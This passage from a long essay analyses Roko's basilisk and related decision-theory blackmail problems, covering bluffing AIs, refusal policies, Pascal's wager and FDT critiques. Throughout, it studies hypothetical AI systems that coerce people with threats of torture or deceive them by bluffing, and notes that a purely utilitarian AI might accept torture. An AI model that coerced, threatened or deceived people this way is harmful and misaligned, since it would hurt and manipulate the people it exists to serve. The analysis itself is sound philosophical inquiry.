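If *G* = 1,000, *k* = 1 and *u* = 0.9, so that nine people in ten refuse, the AI breaks even when *d* is 0.0009. In a group of 10,000, it uses 9,000 units to punish 9,000 people, and nine extra helpers contribute the same amount. Anyone who objects only that torture would waste resources is therefore assuming that real punishment would win over fewer than nine people in 10,000. For a superintelligence that controls a whole planet's resources, *k* might be far smaller.

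Everything depends on *d*, however. If it is zero, punishing loses money whatever the value of *G*.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky's next objection in 2014, which he also made on Marginal Revolution, was that nobody knew enough about a future AI for it to blackmail them. He thought this was true even of people who were deliberately trying to make themselves vulnerable to blackmail.

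The AI would rather bluff than punish anyone. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player most wants to defect while the other player cooperates in the belief that both will. The AI would defect by letting people believe in the punishment, benefiting from their donations and torturing nobody. To rule this out, a donor would have to know the AI well enough to see that it would not cheat. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might manage this if they knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate. He asked why a human would go to so much trouble just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

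Donors who can't tell an AI that would punish from one that is bluffing are equally likely to help either, so *d* is zero even if they are terrified. They may give a great deal of money out of fear, but the AI benefits from that money whether or not it ever punishes anyone.

"Bluff" is a slightly misleading word here. Vaniver, another commenter in *Todays xkcd*, noted that a person who is present can deceive you by manipulating what you see. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't do this, so its "bluff" consists of people's own incorrect or incomplete reasoning about it.

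Such mistakes are likely. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a person. People predict one another fairly well because they all have human brains. When they try to simulate an AI, according to the article, they end up telling themselves a story based on their own fears.

Mitchell Porter, the LessWrong member who had objected to the secrecy, illustrated the problem on Reddit with a story about Tom Carmody from New York and an AI called Egbert. Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley, a science fiction writer. Tom knows about Egbert only because he happened to daydream about an AI exactly like it, and Egbert knows about Tom only because it chose to simulate a person who would have that daydream. Tom takes the daydream seriously and buys the books, though he could just as easily have imagined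 an Egbert that demanded he burn them.

A defender of Roko could reply that donors don't need the AI's source code, only a line of reasoning that is slightly more likely to convince them of the threat when it is real. Suppose that, of the people who think the question through, 52% conclude that the AI would punish them if it really would, and 50% conclude this if it would not. Suppose also that being convinced makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to help. Then *d* is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, which is just above the break-even point. So it is not enough to object that people would have to simulate the AI perfectly.

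But an AI that follows TDT would not count every correlation. For example, the essays that frightened donors in 2010 might also influence the people who eventually design the AI. The donors' fears and the AI's behaviour would then be correlated because they had a common cause, like smoking and cancer in the gene example, and TDT ignores such correlations. The threat would give the AI a reason to act only if the AI's own decision were part of the donor's reasoning. It is hard to see how it could be when the donor does not know who will build the AI, when they will build it, or what decision theory it will use.

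### Refusing whatever the AI does

A donor could know the AI's intentions perfectly and still refuse to donate. If the donor would refuse whether the AI would carry out its threat or was bluffing, *d* is again zero, this time because the knowledge doesn't change the donor's decision. Yudkowsky had recommended refusing in this way in 2010, and he later wrote on Reddit that according to the theories he worked on, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". Meta-blackmail would be a threat to punish people for adopting the policy of refusing.

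RowanE, a commenter in *Todays xkcd*, compared this to refusing to negotiate with terrorists and thought it much easier when the threat is purely imaginary. In the same thread, Omid asked whether refusing because Eliezer had said people should would be enough. TobyBartels advised Omid to decide never to give in to any blackmailer who knew of that decision.

Jiro then asked what would happen if the AI had committed itself to punishing refusers even when it gained nothing by doing so. The AI would lose a little each time somebody refused. But people who knew it always carried out its threats might be more likely to submit, and the AI could come out ahead on average across all possible worlds. Jiro compared the AI to terrorists whose ideology makes them do things that harm their own cause. The ideology works like a precommitment, because everyone knows this harm won't deter them. Jiro added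 that humans could in theory commit themselves to refusing in response, but that most people probably couldn't manage it.

A commenter called bogus replied that precommitment makes little sense between parties who can only predict each other, because each simply has whatever bargaining position it has. Jiro answered that the AI doesn't have to commit before the human does, only before it learns what the human decided, just as a player in Newcomb's problem chooses before opening the box. wedrifid objected that an AI can't commit to anything until it exists. That is true, but an agent following UDT acts as if it had already made the commitments it would have wanted to make, so the objection doesn't rule out the AI Jiro described.

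Jiro's AI still has to gain more than it uses, and the calculation shows how it could. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 people refuse whatever happens, while the last one helps if the AI is a punisher but not if it is a bluffer. If the AI has to treat everyone alike, it gains 1,000 units from that one person and uses 999 to punish everybody else. So it would punish them all, and the 999 would suffer because of somebody else's weakness. wedrifid had a similar worry, that other humans are part of the game too and their actions may make it useful for the AI to hurt you.

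If the AI can recognise the people who would never give in, it does better by leaving them alone, because it still gains the 1,000 units and saves the 999. Refusal therefore protects people completely only if the AI can tell who would never give in, or if practically everyone would firmly refuse.

RationalWiki's article on the basilisk argues that an AI that punishes copies of people must be able to tell whether those people ignore blackmail. If its copy of you is too crude to reveal that you do, it is also too crude to be you, and torturing it does not punish you. The article also doubts that an AI could collect enough information to copy people who died long before, because most of that information would no longer exist. This is a good answer for people who expect the AI to arrive after they die. An AI that arrived sooner could look up who had donated and punish the living people who hadn't,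 without knowing why they refused.

Jiro may also have been too pessimistic about human weakness. In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a later forum thread, one commenter argued that the basilisk fails because people are lazy and human psychology can't process acausal blackmail, so nobody changes how much they invest in AI because of it. Laziness keeps *d* at zero as well as deliberate refusal does, so people who could never bind themselves to a policy may still be safe because they never get round to donating. The small donations that worried people reported in the 2016 survey are consistent with this.

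The same commenter had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. The commenter bogus also thought rewards were more plausible than threats, because an AI that was certain to exist would have plenty to offer and people would prefer to deal with one that rewarded them. Jiro expected a mixture of the two. Yudkowsky's policy of ignoring threats and accepting good bargains does not rule out such a bargain. But a promise has the same weakness as a threat. When somebody in *Todays xkcd* proposed retelling the story with rewards, FiftyTwo asked why the AI would reward people who had already helped it. Unless its helpers can distinguish an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't, the AI has no reason to reward them.

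In 2015 nobody had proved that TDT or UDT recommends refusing blackmail. According to the LessWrong wiki, nobody had proved that either theory recommends giving in, and such a recommendation would suggest that the theory wasn't the ideal theory of rational choice. This is a sensible test, but it can't show that the existing theories pass. Formal work on the question was just beginning.

### The reader who might be a copy

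*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to get round the standard answer, which is to ignore blackmail, by using an argument that involves no blackmail. It attributes this argument to Roko, though the argument is much closer to Armstrong's AI in a box.

Suppose a mind is a computation, so that your experiences could be part of a simulation. You ask whether you should do everything you can to create an observer who asks this same question and suffers horribly if they answer no. If you answer no, you may be such an observer, created by somebody who answered yes.

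The poster then tried to show that this is likely. The world appears to have about seven billion people, of whom perhaps one in 10,000 ever asks the question. If people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, almost every observer is asking it. You are therefore 10,000 times more likely to be asking it in a universe full of these simulations than in the world as it appears to be. This reasoning relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers.

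If the simulated universe seemed a one-in-a-billion possibility beforehand, evidence of that strength raises its probability to only about one in 100,000. The poster admitted that the same argument would support any theory in which most observers were having exactly your thoughts, and that it might lead to solipsism. The poster also described another way of counting, in which each universe contains exactly one observer who is you, so asking the question gives you no evidence about which universe you are in.

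Another difficulty with the story is that somebody has to be the first to fill the universe with simulations. That person isn't in one of them, and so has nothing to fear from answering no. The first person might not know this, but the argument then depends on a great many people acting on a fear that was originally groundless.

The argument could also apply to the AI itself. RationalWiki's editors note that it could never rule out being in a test run by an even more powerful AI to see whether it would torture people. A commenter in the later thread argued similarly that blackmailers are the people who worry most about blackmail. An AI that believed in threats like these would try to please its own possible simulator rather than punish long-dead humans with no power over it. The commenter allowed for one exception, that the simulator might want it to punish them, but the AI has no obvious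 way to find out whether this is so.

### Would an AI with human values torture anyone?

On Reddit, Yudkowsky put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at "~0". He added that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. Roko had also recommended building a different AI, so they disagreed only about whether one based on CEV would behave this way. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky thought it would not, because torture and threats of blackmail are contrary to common human values.

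This conclusion is a little hasty, because human societies often threaten people with punishment, partly to deter them, and nobody can say exactly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. But most people think it unjust to punish someone for breaking a rule that nobody had announced, and hardly anyone thinks that failing to give away all one's spare money deserves torture. Anyone who expects more knowledge and thought to reverse these opinions needs to explain why.

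RowanE reasoned that the lives saved by an earlier start would outweigh the harm. wedrifid answered that anyone who considered an AI friendly even though it would torture them was "confused in a way that is dangerous".

So far *k* has covered only the resources the AI uses, but an AI that cares about people must also count the suffering it inflicts. If nine people in ten refuse, at most one in ten can be helping because of the threat, so *d* is at most 0.1 and *dG* is at most 100. Punishing can't be worthwhile if *k* is more than about 111. An AI would therefore not punish anyone if it thought torturing one person was worse than losing about a ninth of what one helper provides.

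A utilitarian could reply that *G* is much too small. RationalWiki's article preserves an exchange from the original thread in which someone thought that even a one-in-a-billion chance of Roko's AI was too high, and someone else replied that even that chance could matter because 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. When the gain is that large, an AI that only adds up benefits and harms will accept almost any amount of torture, provided *d* is not zero. An AI will refuse if it shares the human belief that some things are wrong whatever the total. The objection from human values is therefore strong against CEV as Yudkowsky imagined it, but much weaker against the utilitarian AI that Roko seems to have had in mind.

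RationalWiki's editors question whether an early start is worth so much. They ask why an AI that can copy the dead accurately enough to punish them couldn't also copy the people it was "too late to save". If a copy is the same person, those deaths would be reversible, and the AI would lose much less by arriving late. This objection undermines the version of the argument that counts deaths per day. It is weaker against Roko's own sentence, which was about the chance of a good outcome, because if humanity went extinct there might never be a Friendly AI to bring anyone back.

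One could drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent and say an AI with entirely different values might make the threat. That avoids the objection, but it removes what little guidance people had about what the AI would want from them.

### Pascal's wager and the other gods

Pascal's wager works even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the reward or punishment is infinite and what the believer gives up is finite. The basilisk argument has the same structure, except that the punishment is enormous but finite, and the only reward is avoiding it.

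Pointing out that the scenario is improbable isn't enough, because the punishment is so large. According to RationalWiki, the basilisk requires about a dozen assumptions. RationalWiki also correctly notes that each extra condition makes a story less probable, even if it makes it more convincing. But if ten independent conditions each have an even chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in 1,024. That is almost high enough to make Alice comply if the punishment is 10,000 units.

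A more promising answer to Pascal is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing only out of self-interest. The equivalent for the basilisk is an AI that punishes the people who helped. The editors' example is AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills almost everyone and torments the five survivors. Donors to AI research would have done better trying to stop AM. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky made this objection in the original discussion, saying that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to postulate as Roko's, and Roko accepted it in 2020.

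Whether the threats cancel depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help, and *q* the chance of one that punishes people who did. Suppose either punishment is a loss of 10,000 units and helping is a loss of 10, as it was for Alice. The expected loss is then 10,000*p* from refusing and 10,000*q* + 10 from helping. If *p* is 0.002, Roko's figure of 1 in 500, the results are as follows:

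| Value of *q* | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| 0.001 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | Help |

When the two probabilities are equal, the threats cancel and only the burden of helping is left, so refusing is better. Refusing is still better if *p* exceeds *q* by less than one in 1,000. But if the punishments are worth 10 million units, the gap has to be less than one in a million. With infinite punishments, as in Pascal's version, any gap would decide the matter. So the larger the threat, the more precisely the probabilities have to match, and the harder it is to explain why they should.

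The usual explanation is that we don't know which of these AIs is likelier, and RationalWiki's editors say there is no reason to consider one much likelier than another. But not knowing which of two probabilities is larger is different from knowing that they are equal. In the comments on *Todays xkcd*, AmagicalFishy asked why anyone should worry about this AI and not about one that gives eternal bliss to everybody who didn't help build the basilisk. RowanE replied that people do know something about future AIs, because humans will build them. Much about those AIs is still speculation, but that doesn't justify assuming that every possible AI is matched by an equally likely one with opposite incentives.

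It isn't obvious whether this knowledge makes *p* or *q* larger. Human designers would presumably rather build an AI that favours its helpers than one that torments them, and an AI that punished its helpers would discourage people from creating it. Both considerations make *p* larger than *q*. But people horrified by the basilisk would have a reason to build AmagicalFishy's AI, and an AI that wanted to exist in place of a rival would have a reason to threaten the rival's supporters. These considerations make *q* larger. The two sets of considerations would have to balance very closely to cancel an enormous threat.

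Another response is to refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous harms. LessWrong members already called arguments that exploit such probabilities "Pascal's mugging", and in 2012 Nick Szabo wrote about "Pascal's scams", criticizing people who predict a singularity, among others. Anyone who responds this way has to explain which small probabilities should still affect decisions, since the case for giving to SIAI also relied on one.

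Even if a donor can't find a way out of the wager, it gives the donor a reason to pay without giving the AI a reason to punish. Pascal took from Christian teaching the premise that God would reward and punish people whether or not they could foresee it. Roko's AI punishes only if doing so brings in more help than bluffing would. A donor who gives because of a one-in-a-million chance of torture, and can't tell what the AI would really do, will give just as much if the AI is bluffing. The more a donor's fear depends on the mere possibility of punishment, the less reason it gives the AI to carry out the threat.

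## Blackmail problems in decision theory, 2015 to 2019

Yudkowsky had maintained since 2010 that rational agents ignore blackmail, but he had no finished theory that implied this. His colleagues at MIRI then wrote blackmail problems with exact rules and sums of money, so that anyone could work out what each decision theory recommends. Soares and Fallenstein set out several of these problems in a 2014 technical report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and a 2015 conference accepted a shorter version. Yudkowsky and Soares retold two of them in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) to support a new theory.

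Neither paper analyses Roko's scenario. In the 2014 report, the AI is the victim and the blackmailer is a human researcher. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to design an AI that makes good decisions, and an AI that any clever stranger can extort money from is badly designed. The problems they studied are still relevant to Roko's argument because they concern what a target should do when somebody has predicted its response.

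### Paying for good news

In the first problem, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the AI $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the AI's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the message but doesn't reveal which case applies.

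Soares and Fallenstein call this the evidential blackmail problem. They do not calculate the average cost of each policy, but it follows from their figures.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message arrives, AI loses $100 million | No message, AI loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | No message, AI loses nothing | Message arrives, AI loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

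An agent loses an average of $0.6 million to scandals under either policy. An agent whose policy is to pay also gives the researcher an average of $99.6 million and gets nothing in return, because the scandal is equally likely either way.

Yet an AI that follows EDT pays when the message arrives. Given the message, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so the AI would lose $100 million. Refusing would prove that there is one, so it would lose $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, because paying would be better news. This comparison doesn't depend on the 0.4%, so the AI would pay even if the chance of a scandal had been one in a billion, as long as the researcher asked for less than the scandal would cost.

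The researcher's rule creates this correlation. Before any message is sent, the AI's willingness to pay is unrelated to whether there is a scandal. But the researcher never writes to a payer when there is a scandal, or to a refuser when there isn't one, so among the AIs that get a message, payment always coincides with the absence of a scandal. If an AI following EDT could commit itself before the researcher made the prediction, it would commit to refusing.

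An AI that follows CDT refuses in any case, because paying can't change whether there is a scandal. If it knows it will refuse, it can infer from the message that the scandal is real, but paying would only add $100 million to its losses.

Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the AI with a homeowner who has heard that termites may have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest but greedy predictor asks her for $1,000 under the same rule. They called this version XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement of related work, presented XOR blackmail as a new problem in which EDT fails, although only the name and the story were new.

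Defenders of EDT already had answers to the smoking example. Ellery Eells argued that the gene can influence the choice only through a craving. Once smokers have noticed the craving, they learn nothing more about their genes by lighting a cigarette. Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose only acts they would still endorse if they assumed they were going to do them. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains why neither defence works against XOR blackmail, where the correlation is perfect. However well the homeowner knows her own mind, a refusal would still prove that she has termites. If she expects to pay, she endorses paying for the same reason.

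XOR blackmail also separates theories that agree about Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", meaning that it chooses acts because they are good signs rather than because they do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, since several of EDT's rivals also recommend taking one box. One of those rivals, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, recommends refusing the termite letter's demand.

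"Blackmail" is a misleading name for this problem, because the researcher threatens nothing and has no control over the scandal. Roko's AI would inflict the harm itself. Donors would be making the homeowner's mistake if they gave only because giving was a sign that the future AI would be kind, but Roko's donors were supposed to fear what the AI would do to them in response to their choice.

### A program that nobody can stop

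Soares and Fallenstein's second problem contains a real threat. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the AI at least $150 million. Once released, the virus will activate unless the AI pays $100 million within 24 hours. The researcher hates risk and will release it only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their version mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She writes a program that sends the victim a blackmail letter, then publishes the information unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million. She can't stop the program once it starts. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay after receiving the letter.

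This fills the gap that a reader had found in Armstrong's model of the baron and the countess. Armstrong had simply assumed that the baron was bound to carry out a threat that would hurt him. Here the blackmailer only has to be willing to start the program, and she starts it only when she expects it never to publish anything. She can't bluff, because the program sends the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three victims. Carl follows CDT. When the letter arrives, the program is already running and nothing he does can change that, so he pays $1,000 rather than lose $1 million by refusing. Eve follows EDT. Given that the letter has arrived, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1 million if she refuses, so she pays too. The blackmailer starts the program because she foresees both decisions. Either victim would gladly spend money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

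Fiona follows functional decision theory (FDT), the academic version of the ideas behind TDT. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Fiona considers each possible output and supposes that everything that depends on it, including an accurate prediction of it, changes to match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

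With the letter in her hand, Fiona reasons as follows.

1. The question is what her decision function should output when the input is a blackmail letter.
2. Suppose the output is "pay". The blackmailer has worked this out in advance and started the program, so Fiona loses $1,000.
3. Suppose the output is "refuse". The blackmailer has worked this out too and left the program alone, so there is no letter and Fiona loses nothing.
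4. The second result is better, so she refuses.

Fiona can suppose in the third step that nobody sent the letter she is holding, absurd as that looks, because she uses the letter only to identify the question she is answering, which is what to do after receiving a letter. She still considers worlds without a letter when she compares the possible answers. Carl and Eve use the letter to rule out every world in which it never came, and then choose the best of what remains.

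Soares and Fallenstein explained a similar refusal by saying that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. This kind of uncertainty gives Fiona a reason to refuse, although it gave Dave a reason to surrender in Armstrong's story about the AI in a box. If Fiona exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, her refusal prevents the program from starting, so a perfect predictor never sends her a letter.

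Fiona also refuses to pay in the termite problem. A different output would change whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. Suppose the letter has come, she has refused and the termites are real. Asked what would have happened if she had been going to pay, she would say that the predictor would not have written to her. Carl would say that he would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would require a perfect predictor to have made a mistake. Carl's answer does no harm here, but Yudkowsky and Soares blame the same reasoning for his losses in Newcomb's problem.

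Carl could avoid mechanical blackmail if he bound himself to refuse early enough. Soares and Fallenstein devised a third problem, retro blackmail, to show that an agent following CDT may not do this even when it can. The researcher with the virus already has the AI's original source code. The AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides what to do, and the researcher has to predict from the original code whether it will do so.

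An AI following CDT treats the researcher's prediction as separate from its own choice. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus will be released whatever it does now, and binding itself to refuse would mean losing $150 million instead of $100 million, so it declines to rewrite itself. If it were sure that the AI in the researcher's prediction would also decline, it would even spend $49 million to prevent the change. An AI that reasoned as Fiona does would expect its predicted self to reach the same conclusion it did, so it would rewrite itself and the researcher would not release the virus.

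### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Fiona refuses a threat only when a policy of refusing costs less on average than a policy of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, so Fiona refuses. She does so even if she gets a letter by mistake and knows that refusing will cost her $1 million.

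The two policies cost the same when the chance of a mistake is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that she pays if the chance is 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost of refusing $1,100.

More generally, if the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, Fiona refuses when the chance that a refuser is threatened anyway is less than the demand divided by the threatened loss. For the stock-market AI this fraction is two-thirds, so an AI that reasoned like her could refuse even if the researcher released the virus against just over half of refusers. The fraction shrinks as the threatened loss grows, as Alice's threshold for paying Bob did.

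A blackmailer might also start the program regardless of how she expected Fiona to respond. Refusing would then not prevent the letter, so Fiona would pay, as Carl and Eve do. Yudkowsky's statement that rational agents ignore blackmail is therefore too broad as a description of FDT. Fiona ignores only the threats that people make because they expect her to give in. A further question is whether a blackmailer could profit by deliberately becoming someone who threatens regardless. This leads to commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself first.

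| Problem | Carl (CDT) | Eve (EDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential or XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% chance of threatening a refuser | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.11% chance of threatening a refuser | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Mechanical blackmail, program started regardless | Pays | Pays | Pays |

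### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmailer

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit it, but the editors rejected it. In 2018 he published his criticisms on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) eventually presented FDT in a leading journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*.

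In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the victim if it became public. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn them a useful reputation. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but sometimes makes mistakes, so even a follower of FDT could receive the demand. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this irrelevant once the demand has arrived, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

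If ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz's victim would therefore have to be very unlucky to be threatened. But unlucky people also need to know what to do, and it is hard to tell them that saving a dollar was worth being ruined.

Schwarz admitted that this was a weak objection by itself, since neither side could prove its verdict from premises the other accepted. He had a stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that followers of FDT end up better off. Among people who have already received a demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything, so followers of CDT do far better. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Schwarz agreed that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count those demands,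 but added that the engineer should avoid FDT in a world where somebody punished its followers.

He also suggested that giving an agent pride is a simpler way to make blackmailers leave it alone. A proud victim would rather bring the blackmailer down and suffer for it than submit, so even under CDT he should refuse. Blackmailers who know this have no reason to approach him. Being a refuser may therefore be useful whether or not FDT is true. Unlike Fiona, though, the proud victim wants revenge, so he at least gets that if the blackmailer makes a mistake, while Fiona only loses her money.

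Schwarz's other criticism is of Fiona's third step, where she judges refusing by imagining a world in which no letter arrives. She never refuses anything in that world, so Schwarz takes her to be asking what would be the case if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen, in the ordinary sense, if she refused. But FDT is a fixed function, so supposing that it gives an output it doesn't give is like supposing that a correct sum has a different answer. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossible supposition, including that the letter comes anyway.

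Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they describe finding out what depends on a decision function as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their intent is clear in mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer's prediction depends on the victim's decision by stipulation. It is much harder to decide what a donor in 2010 should imagine changing about an AI that nobody had designed.

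### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) mentions blackmail only in passing. In its main example, a player must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the player to death if they take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if she expected the player to take the right one, and she left a note saying that she did expect this. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

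Under FDT, the player should take the left box even though the bomb is in it. People who would take the left box almost always find it empty and save $100, and this outweighs a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong. According to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

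The bomb example has almost the same structure as mechanical blackmail by someone who can make mistakes, with the bomb in place of the running program and the $100 in place of the payment. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs should therefore tell Fiona to pay when she is certain that the program is running and that her payment will stop it.

MacAskill accepts that it can be good to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail. He would use CDT to assess both acts and kinds of person. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even when it is better to be a cooperative person, for instance if other people can tell who is cooperative. He says similar reasoning applies to blackmail. A victim who refuses would then be acting irrationally because of a character that it was rational to have.

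This is awkward as advice, because anyone who would follow it and pay when a letter arrives is not a refuser. MacAskill could answer that a standard for judging acts doesn't have to be a method for choosing them. In his example, checkmate decides who wins a game of chess, but players choose their moves by rules of thumb. A person could likewise follow the rule "never pay" and admit that it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

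MacAskill also doubts that most predictors resemble Fiona's calculator. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run or represent the player's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT the player should treat the correlation as a coincidence and take both boxes. Fiona would likewise pay a blackmailer who chose victims by nationality, because her reasoning would have no connection with the blackmailer's guess.

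### Before the letter or after it

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of irrationality by pointing out that Carl and Eve would both bind themselves in advance to refuse mechanical blackmail. They argue that if this is rational, refusing without binding oneself first should be too. Some causal decision theorists reply that it is not irrational to want to be bound before the prediction and free after it.

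In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn, a defender of FDT, replies to a blackmail case like Schwarz's. Heighn argues that the decision first takes place in the blackmailer's head, as a prediction. Heighn supposes that the blackmailer threatens only one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of the people who would refuse to pay. On Heighn's account, paying $1 almost every time is worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1 million. Heighn would have people ask which theory they want to run, knowing that they might meet such a blackmailer.

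Abram Demski gave the fullest version of this reply in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He wrote mainly about UDT, which he considered a clearer example of the same approach because it judges every policy by the probabilities that define the problem. He objected to starting with the bomb already in view, because he thought a decision problem should specify how the player came to face it. If a blackmailer predicts perfectly and threatens only people who will pay, someone who would refuse can never receive the letter.

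MacAskill had argued that judging choices by earlier beliefs leads to silly results. Someone who once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy, judged beforehand, is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. An agent using UDT can therefore respond to what it learns. It acts differently from an ordinary agent only when a predictor's earlier behaviour depends on how the agent would respond.

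Schwarz had similar arguments with readers of his blog. One of them, artifax, wrote that a refuser who receives a demand from an infallible blackmailer is a contradiction, and that FDT does better on average if the blackmailer is fallible. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors, and he agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. But he preferred to test a theory by how well its followers do in each problem they face, however they got into it, though he admitted he couldn't prove that this test was better.

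Another reader quoted dxu, a LessWrong user who had suggested that the victim in Schwarz's example might exist only as a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. On dxu's view, the victim's choice to pay or refuse determines whether the victim is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He thought he understood the point behind dxu's suggestion, but saw no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

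Both sides agree that people who refuse blackmail receive fewer threats, and that a person who has already received a threat loses more by refusing. They disagree about whether to judge the choice from before or after the letter arrives, and another blackmail problem seems unlikely to settle that disagreement.

### What Roko's donors have in common with Fiona

Roko's AI, like the mechanical blackmailer, has a reason to threaten people only if the threat makes them more likely to comply. FDT therefore gives some formal support to Yudkowsky's 2010 recommendation to refuse blackmail.

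The donors, however, have no letter. They have only read a forum post by a human being, while Carl and Eve have proof that the program is running. Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections both assume a danger that already exists, so they give donors a weaker reason to obey. A donor who follows CDT still has to ask how likely an AI is to punish people who didn't help.

The events also happen in a different order. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer predicts the victim's choice, starts the program and sends the letter before the victim chooses. In Roko's story, the donor chooses first and the AI decides how to respond many years later. Yudkowsky and Soares's example includes a program that carries out the punishment automatically. Roko's story has no such program, so the AI must still have a reason to punish the donor. Yudkowsky and Soares also worked out what FDT recommends to a victim but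 not to a blackmailer, while Roko needed an AI whose own reasoning would lead it to make the threat.

In the MIRI problems, only the researcher needs to be a good predictor. The researcher reads the AI's source code, and the AI learns of the threat from a message. Roko's donors get no message, so they would also have to predict the AI, which could be bluffing.

Carl and Eve also know who is threatening them, how much she wants and what will happen once they have paid. Roko's donors don't know which AI will exist or what it will want from them. A donor who follows FDT can disregard any AI that would spare people whose refusal it foresaw. The donor still has to consider AIs that can't recognise refusers or would punish them anyway, and weigh the chance of punishment against the cost of giving, as Carl would.

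## Can an agent be made safe from threats?

Fiona can refuse mechanical blackmail because her blackmailer checks beforehand whether she will pay. Since 2019, people have argued mostly about blackmailers who don't check, including some who have deliberately made themselves unable to. Against them, a policy of never giving in can lead to very large losses.

### What nobody has proved

No theorem shows that an agent following TDT, UDT or FDT is safe from blackmail. A theorem covering every blackmailer would be false, because Fiona, the FDT agent, pays a blackmailer who starts the program no matter how she will respond. A narrower theorem would have to define blackmail and specify which blackmailers it covers, and both are difficult.

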